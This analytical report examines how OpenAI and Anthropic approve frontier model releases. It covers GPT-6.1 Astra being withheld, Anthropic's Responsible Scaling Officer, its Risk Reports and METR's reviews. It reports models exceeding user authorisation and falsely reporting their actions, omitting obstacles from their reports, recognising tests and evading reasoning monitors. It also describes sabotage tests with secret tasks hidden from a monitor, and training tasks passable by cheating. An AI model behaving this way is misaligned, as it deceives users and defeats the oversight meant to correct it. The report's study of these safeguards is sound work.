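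Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back for directions. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may not discover that the model has exceeded its authority.

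OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though its ability to monitor the model had declined, so a worse result on a safety measure does not automatically stop a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably treated differently because the model's actual behaviour had become worse. OpenAI describes alignment as its main protection and monitoring as a second layer. Releasing a less aligned model would have been hard to defend when monitoring had also become less reliable.

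It is harder to establish how strict the standard was. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but that is difficult to assess without the scores. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but thought the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

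#### Who said no?

None of these accounts identifies the person or body that made the decision. Jain explained it as head of safety systems, but SAG, management or Altman personally could have made it. The SSC might also have used its power to halt the release. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI had made it without a regulator, which is consistent with all these possibilities. Barez welcomed the decision but said there should be a way to find out how companies make such choices.

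The most likely explanation is probably that safety staff reported the bad results, SAG recommended against release and management agreed. If so, the ordinary process worked well and the SSC did not need to overrule anyone. This also fits what Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after their dismissal in October, which was that staff could, until then, raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They had strong reasons to criticise OpenAI, so their praise for its earlier culture is fairly credible.

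OpenAI made this decision despite its drawbacks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson doubted that OpenAI was seeking publicity by calling a model too dangerous to release, partly because investors had been reacting badly to safety worries. OpenAI's willingness to accept these drawbacks makes it more likely that the concern was genuine, though it doesn't show that the reviewers had examined the model thoroughly.

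OpenAI withheld one model and left the rest of its product line largely intact. Deccan Chronicle called the decision a cancellation, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggests something more temporary. According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. OpenAI also released other models from the 6.1 series. Its news page, *Safety*, lists a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra from 26 October and links to GPT-6.1 Sol.

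### GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's account of its process

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after withholding its predecessor. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. This suggests that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem of models exceeding their instructions.

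OpenAI had made less progress on honest reporting. In two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions. Staying silent about a missing file is usually less serious than lying about an unauthorised action, so OpenAI could reasonably treat the two cases differently. But the omissions are similar in kind to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and the Codex instructions won't help customers who use the models elsewhere.

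The system card also contained less reassuring results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages reporting that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. The trend that OpenAI had called serious in September had continued. Reviewers may have had a good argument for going ahead, such as that the improvements in behaviour outweighed the loss of visibility. It is not publicly known who weighed these results, whether anyone objected or how long the review took.

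On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes in general terms how it handles frontier models from research through release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop them from reaching outside systems. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them. After release, it tries to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. The document also covers how OpenAI responds to incidents and discloses them. This approach addresses some of the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in.

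OpenAI organised the account around technical safeguards, with no separate section on who approves a release. About a week earlier, it had announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Such tools make it easier to carry out a decision to stop, but someone still has to make that decision. OpenAI could easily provide much of the missing information by stating in each system card who approved the model and whether the SSC had seen the evidence beforehand.

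## What does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and chief executive decide together whether the company has properly assessed the catastrophic risks of its models and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), a voluntary policy that took effect on 8 July, sets out the rules for the RSO's office. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

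### The officer's duties

The RSO's main duty is to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. Because this includes development, the officer, unlike the DSB, has a say while a model is still in training. The RSO also checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. A similar check might have helped OpenAI before Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, although a contract only helps if the partner keeps to it.

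The Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees how Anthropic carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources. The officer handles reports of violations, proposes changes to the policy, and interprets the text where it is unclear.

These duties are in tension. Anthropic doesn't define a "relevant" decision, for example, so the RSO can probably decide which releases need RSO approval. An employee who objects that the RSO has read a rule too loosely would be challenging the person whose job is to interpret it. But the RSO can't change the policy alone, because Anthropic's board must approve any change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee can approve changes to the *Preparedness Framework*.

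Anthropic does not state in the policy who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. The two share the decision, which suggests that either can block it. That would make the RSO more powerful than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which management can overrule. But a veto would give the RSO little power if the chief executive can replace them.

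### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Most of the written procedure concerns the Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk. Internal experts draft the report, covering what the models can do, how they behave, and how well the safeguards work. For each kind of threat, they analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

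Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review that Claude, the company's own model, wrote of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find errors, but its opinion is weak evidence on whether people can trust models like Claude.

The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the internal criticism and any outside comments that are ready. Seeing the comments is useful because the experts may have revised the report by then, and the final version alone wouldn't show which objections they rejected. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic should do about development and deployment. They are mostly judging an argument, because they have no numerical limit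 to apply.

After approving the report, they must promptly share it with the board and the LTBT, along with their decision and the internal criticism. The directors can therefore read staff objections without relying on an executive's summary. At OpenAI in 2022, by contrast, Toner had to ask for the paperwork on GPT-4. Still, Anthropic's directors and trustees normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it, and neither group has to vote. The directors could presumably overrule the chief executive, as most boards can. The trustees have a slower remedy, since they can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing.

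The written procedure for releasing a model between Risk Reports is much less detailed. A big jump in capability requires a separate analysis, but Anthropic doesn't specify who drafts or criticises it, or when the board learns that the RSO has approved the release. Staff may follow much the same process as for a Risk Report, though the policy doesn't require it.

### When the board and the trustees must approve

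Anthropic might conclude that the AI industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, but that Anthropic should proceed anyway because its rivals would create much the same risk without it. The policy calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, approval from the two executives is not enough, and the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the only case in which the policy gives the trustees a veto over going ahead.

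The extra step makes sense because the argument is easy to misuse. If every frontier developer points to the others, all of them could accept risks that none would accept alone. When Anthropic relies even partly on this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in the report and explain how the comparison affected its conclusions. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax safeguards in response to a rival's release, but doesn't require a board vote.

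The weakness is that, in practice, the chief executive and the RSO will probably decide whether the argument played a major role. If they found the risk acceptable on its own terms and mentioned competitors only in support, their two approvals would be enough. The trustees would read the full report afterwards and could object, but Anthropic might already have acted by then.

### From fixed tests to judgement

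The RSO's job has changed considerably since Anthropic published the first version of the policy in 2023.

| Version | Date | Changes to how Anthropic reviews risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with tests specified in advance |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider duties for the RSO; new Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports; internal critics and outside experts comment |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk Reports and public safety goals; no general pledge to stop without adequate safeguards |
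| 3.2 | April 2026 | LTBT can request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance |

By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that tests specified in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious about others. It also found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Version 2.0 of its policy required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. New reports brought together the evidence on capabilities and safeguards for the people making the decision. This was probably an improvement, but it gave executives more discretion because they had to judge whether the case was convincing.

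In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. In version 3.0 (2026), it separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

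Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on several companies. It argued that if one pauses and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it also aimed to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

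A more practical reason may also have been that a rule that depends on crossing a threshold is hard to apply when the company can't tell whether its models have crossed it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

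The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about that day's changes. The employee wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

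Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This criticism is fair, because the old commitment was prominent and Anthropic couldn't reasonably expect readers to ignore it just because the company had the right to revise it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research group GovAI, was more favourable on balance. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. But it noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

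The rewrite probably made the RSO's job harder. Under the old pledge, an RSO could refuse by pointing to a missing safeguard. The RSO now has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and colleagues can reasonably disagree about that. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development in any circumstances, so the RSO can still refuse, but with less support from the policy's text.

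Anthropic still makes a firmer promise to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, an exceptionally capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risks, in which case Anthropic would have to match their precautions or wait. In both cases, Anthropic would need to know a lot about rivals' unreleased models and private safety work, so neither is likely to come up often.

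### A co-founder as safety officer

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was the first RSO. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over in October 2024, when Anthropic announced version 2.0 of the policy. Anthropic does not name the RSO in the current policy, so readers can't tell from it whether Kaplan still holds the office.

Kaplan is not independent in any ordinary sense. As chief science officer, he has a professional interest in the success of the company's research, and as a co-founder, he presumably has a large financial interest. After the listing, a company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the LTBT does not choose. When Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, approve a Risk Report, both approvers are co-founders.

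Anthropic sets a much stricter standard for outsiders who review its Risk Reports, one that a co-founder would not meet. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their own organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

There are still good reasons to give the job to someone like Kaplan. An RSO must understand the evidence well enough to notice when it is weak, and be able to refuse a chief executive. Murati could check Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo partly because she was a senior executive who could call Kwon directly. A recently hired compliance officer might be more detached but easier to ignore. Anthropic could combine seniority with detachment by keeping a senior scientist as RSO and requiring a third approval from a director or trustee with no role in management.

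### What checks the RSO?

#### The trustees and outside reviewers

The LTBT's members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, which makes the trust the most obvious check on a co-founder. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, though the review can be private. The trustees also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), where they can raise concerns publicly.

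Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees did not ask for a review of the August report, and he thought they should at least do so next time. They may have been satisfied with the report, or have known that outsiders were already examining part of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT, and that it looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". If he is right, outside experts matter more, because the trustees may not be able to find technical faults themselves.

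The main problem with outside review is that it usually comes after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A critical review can embarrass the company and influence its next decision, but it will rarely change the one under review. Anthropic wants to move towards completing outside review before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and may require this later.

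Even a late review can be valuable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risks were low. But METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

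Outside review of significantly redacted reports becomes compulsory once a model is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the automated research threshold, which may happen soon. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, so the RSO cannot prevent a review by judging them minor.

Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Anthropic could therefore argue that its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, does not cover a "highly capable" model. That argument would be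 weak, because Anthropic's plan for what to do once it meets the threshold also includes outside review. But questions of interpretation like this one go first to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

#### Complaints about the RSO

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can report to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The company must investigate, record what it finds and protect the employee from retaliation.

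The board receives a quarterly update on all these reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public. In February 2026, Anthropic internally released an update to its separate reporting policy, which it published in March. The update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route may matter most, since an employee who is unsure how to read a rule may not want to accuse anyone.

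These protections are fairly good as written, but a complaint about one co-founder could go to another and still satisfy the rule, because Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, both sit on the board. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring the recipient to be a director from outside management.

#### Staff and the yearly check

At least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with very few redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to receive the full report. Anthropic said it changed this because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The change is understandable, and 200 readers are still far more than sit on any review board. These readers can compare the public version with the full one and object if the redactions hide something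 important.

Two hundred researchers who understand the tests would be a serious check, but Anthropic doesn't specify how it selects the group. The company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Kokotajlo risked losing valuable equity by refusing to sign such an agreement at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees should find it easier to speak up, though they still have to protect confidential information.

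The yearly outside check is a weaker protection because it covers only procedure. It could catch lapses such as the slightly late tests Anthropic acknowledged in 2024, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the reviewers' findings.

### One officer or a committee?

The best argument for a single officer is that outsiders know whom to hold responsible. If a Risk Report turns out to be badly wrong, the chief executive and the RSO approved it, and neither can claim to have been outvoted. OpenAI usually writes only that "we" decided to release a model. Responsibility was even harder to assign for the DSB, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft ever published the board's members or voting rule.

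Anthropic gives up some of this advantage by not naming the RSO in the policy. The published reasoning is also the company's, so it may not show whether the RSO had doubts, asked for changes, or approved the report only after a long disagreement.

A committee is harder to win over than a single officer, because its members can bring different expertise and support one another against management. It can also record a dissent. But each member may assume that somebody else has checked the difficult part, and a committee that meets a few times a year can easily depend on the staff who brief it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is much more independent than a co-founder, but its part-time directors probably know far less about any particular model.

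Anthropic's arrangement resembles a committee of two co-founders. They probably understand the evidence very well, but they are likely to share assumptions about whether Anthropic should proceed. Written criticism from colleagues helps counter those assumptions only if the two are willing to act on it. Separate approval from the board or the LTBT would be a stronger safeguard, and Anthropic already requires approval from both when a decision to proceed depends heavily on its rivals' actions.

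## What do Anthropic's records show about how its sign-offs were made?

Anthropic has published a good deal about the evidence behind its sign-offs, including mistakes that make it look careless, but much less about the sign-offs themselves. Outsiders can often see what evidence the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had, but not what they asked about it or whether they ever sent a case back.

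### Four early lapses

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and admitted four shortfalls. The mildest was that staff had finished the latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, a delay that hardly matters. Anthropic explained that the extra time had helped testers get better results out of the model, which is plausible.

A more serious problem was that some tests left out basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the tester asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, where the model tries a task several times and the tester keeps the best attempt. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and its staff had disclosed the gaps in the internal Capability Report.

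Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic had no technique that could confidently predict the effects of such an increase, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

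Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right. But it responded to three of them at least partly by changing the policy. It doubled the test interval to six months, clarified the ambiguous wording and added a note about the safety margin. Each change is defensible. It makes sense, for example, to extend a deadline that leads to rushed tests. But a company that changes the rules it has failed to meet can comply with them afterwards without becoming more careful.

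### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which it had not applied to any model before. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give enough help with chemical or biological weapons to require these standards. It applied them without having established that they were required. This is probably the best example among Anthropic's early decisions of reviewers choosing caution when they were unsure.

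ASL-3 has two parts, a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft. Anthropic described in a report how it had implemented both. The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and can block them. Anthropic's 2024 plans combined these with user vetting, slower and deeper monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

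Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and few companies could stop a determined expert on their own staff. But the timing is awkward, because Anthropic eased the standard just before having to meet it.

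### The 2025 pilot report

Anthropic later tried a fuller kind of review on the same model. Anthropic (2025) assessed whether Opus 4 might, of its own accord, sabotage the organisations using it in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The policy did not require this report. Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August and the final version on 26 October, after reviews by METR and by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It published both reviews with the report. The reviewers saw the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and commented on whether it was right to remove them.

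Anthropic argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks to carry out a complicated plan, could not reliably hide its reasoning, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. It then considered nine ways a model could do serious damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

The test techniques were again a weak point. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful secret one, and has to complete the secret task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4 was easy to catch when it reasoned at length, because it always mentioned the secret task. This is reassuring only if the testers had drawn out the model's full ability, and Anthropic said it was "not highly confident" that they had in any of its three sabotage tests. It also said its training methods had probably discouraged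 Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning was weaker evidence than it seemed.

After the reviews, Anthropic edited the report to describe the situation more clearly, but added no new safeguards. Customers had been using Opus 4 for five months by then, so even a highly critical review could not have delayed the release. The pilot was useful mainly as practice. While METR was still finishing its work, Anthropic found that two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes recognised that they were being tested. It took this as a warning that its alignment tests might soon stop working.

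### The survey behind the Claude Opus 4.6 decision

Outsiders have most closely examined Anthropic's February 2026 sign-off, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The threshold was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

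Anthropic announced the finding on 10 February. It published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 the same day, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report addressed many of the same issues, so a wrong answer about the threshold would have done less harm.

Two weeks later Anthropic repeated the conclusion in its first Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that models already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could not show how far Opus 4.6 was from the threshold. Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

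#### The question and the answers

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose it and five did not. Anthropic then sent the five direct messages. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Afterward, four of them put the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different one. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

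Anthropic checked whether people had understood the question only when their answers suggested danger. Checking for misunderstanding is reasonable, but this check could only remove false alarms. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, and assumed a harder threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out.

#### METR's criticism

| Feature of the survey or argument | METR's concern | How serious METR thought it was |
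|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer was "below 50%" | Could mean anything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff estimated the model's abilities themselves | People tend to judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant |
| Anthropic considered only full automation | AI could speed up research dangerously before that | Significant |
| AI research stood in for other sciences | No explicit argument that it would be automated first | Significant |
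| One missing answer counted as a "no" | Misstated the result | Significant, until Anthropic corrects it |
| Follow-up with only five people | Could push answers towards lower risk | Minor |
| Title and wording of the survey | Could lead staff to understate the model's abilities | Minor |
| 16 responses | Small sample | Minor |

The answer options were probably the worst flaw. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance of crossing the threshold within three months, which would be alarming, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write a percentage.

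The survey's wording made it easy for employees who wanted the launch to go smoothly to tell which answer would help. It began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and its key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR also had good reason to doubt that staff could estimate these things at all. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The trial shows that such estimates can be badly wrong, although the same error at Anthropic would have made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was.

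The objection about partial automation will probably matter longest. An AI system might run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research. The system would not have fully automated the work, but progress could still become dangerously fast.

#### Right answer, weak evidence

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the Risk Report "inadequate to establish this". METR based its agreement largely on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Anthropic's reviewers could not have had the evidence from public use, because they had to decide before the release.

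The chief executive and the RSO may have had better evidence than the public. Anthropic privately gave METR some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, examples of the model's mistakes and an internal review of the report. METR found that this information made it more believable that the risk was low, but METR still needed outside evidence to be convinced.

METR received the private material on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements 19 days later. The internal critics may have raised the same problems earlier, in which case the executives approved the report despite them. Otherwise, Anthropic's own staff missed flaws that METR found with less access. Either way, the executives could reasonably have approved the conclusion if they were relying on the private evidence, but they should have asked for a report that supported that conclusion.

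The Risk Report's summary also made a stronger claim than the section METR reviewed. In the summary, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to automate research fully, but in the section it wrote only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. The survey might support the weaker claim but hardly supports the stronger one, so a director who read only the summary would have come away too optimistic.

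Anthropic's known response was limited but constructive. Its staff discussed the criticisms with METR in a shared Slack channel. METR expected the company to correct the sentence about the 16 participants, so in May it published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. The correction would fix the description of the survey but would not make the survey stronger evidence.

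Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, but it did not use the veto or remove any text. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. The review was harsh, so the veto probably did not soften it much. But a company with a veto could publish only its favorable reviews, which would mislead outsiders about how its reviews usually turn out.

#### Later threshold decisions

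By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was using a test called CoBench to measure how many real problems from its past research a model could diagnose, excluding those an earlier model solved reliably. Its best internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Unlike the survey, CoBench shows roughly how close a model is to replacing the staff, but Anthropic chose the 85% threshold itself, so reviewers still have to judge whether it is right.

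Anthropic still depends on small groups of people to judge weapons risks from its models. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, it concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and use a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence found that this conclusion depended mostly on tests with human experts. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A large sample may be impossible because few people have this expertise, but with so few participants, one expert's mistake could change the result.

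### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to offer it to the general public. It considered the model too good at finding security flaws, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic gave a small group of customers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, beginning with organisations that would use the model to secure software.

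Anthropic also introduced a review before staff could widely use the model as an agent that acts on computers with little supervision. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a 24-hour process that concentrated on alignment. A day is very short for a model this capable. But staff use can be riskier than public use because the model works inside the company's own systems, so a short check at this stage may prevent more harm than a longer one before the public release.

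Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains the decision to go ahead with Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the model was its best-aligned so far, but also much more capable than earlier ones, and that staff used it with less supervision. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because so few outsiders had access, it left harm from external use out of this assessment, so the sign-off covered only the restricted release.

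In the same document, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. One check was meant to find training tasks that reward bad behaviour, such as those a model can pass by cheating. It caught many but missed some until the model had trained on them, and Anthropic had not measured how well it worked. The company thought the errors were tolerable for this model but reflected a standard of care that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Reviewers had apparently accepted work they would not accept again, which is defensible only if the work improved quickly.

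#### Did early access break the policy?

Critics alleged that Anthropic let some partners use Mythos Preview before publishing the safety analysis the RSP required. The evidence for this is thin. According to gentic.news, a secondary news site, the dispute was about timing, since Anthropic published a system card, the risk update and an account of its decision-making under the RSP on 7 April.

To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know when the first partner got access and whether the policy then in force treated limited access as a release. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India raised a similar question about whether giving a small first group of users access counts as a release. On 26 May, seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic refined its rules for updates on the risks of individual models between Risk Reports. It may have been responding to this dispute, but it did not give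 that as the reason.

If the allegation is true, the direct harm was probably small, because there were few partners and the analysis existed soon afterwards. It would matter more whether the chief executive and the RSO had approved the early access. If they had, the only lapse was in publication. Otherwise, partners were using the model without a sign-off.

#### The general release in June

In June Anthropic released a still more capable model in two forms. According to its system card, Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners. Splitting the release gave reviewers a useful alternative to approving or rejecting the model outright, but it made the decision depend heavily on the safeguards working.

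Before this release, Anthropic found a bug that trained the model to imitate examples of bad behaviour when it should have learned only to report them. Fixing the bug largely corrected the model's behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted the training from before the mistake, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic attributed this to an "abundance of caution", but he thought it was simply the right thing to do. He has a point, though a company in a hurry could have kept the repaired model.

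### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. In it, the company disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company was not slowing its development more broadly. Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, or just specialised for internal work. The decision to keep it internal is therefore not good evidence that a reviewer refused a release.

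#### Review before internal use

Section 2.18 of the report describes how Anthropic reviews a model before its own staff can use it. According to Mowshowitz, this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mainly of discussions among the key people involved. Most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, because the final one has only just finished training. As an extra precaution with Model 2, Anthropic started with a limited deployment in places with better controls.

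Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had a formal review at this stage, but argued that this should perhaps be the main review, since internal use may be the greatest danger. His argument is persuasive for a model like Model 2, which may never be released publicly and so may never go through the longer review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Waiting for better evidence would leave staff without their best tool for weeks, but the alternative is to rely on conversations about an older version.

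#### The contractor gap

The most serious lapse in the report lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, the classifiers Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4 did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

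A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers to suspicious conversations. The gap lasted so long because nobody saw any warnings from these platforms, and the lack of warnings could easily have looked like good behaviour.

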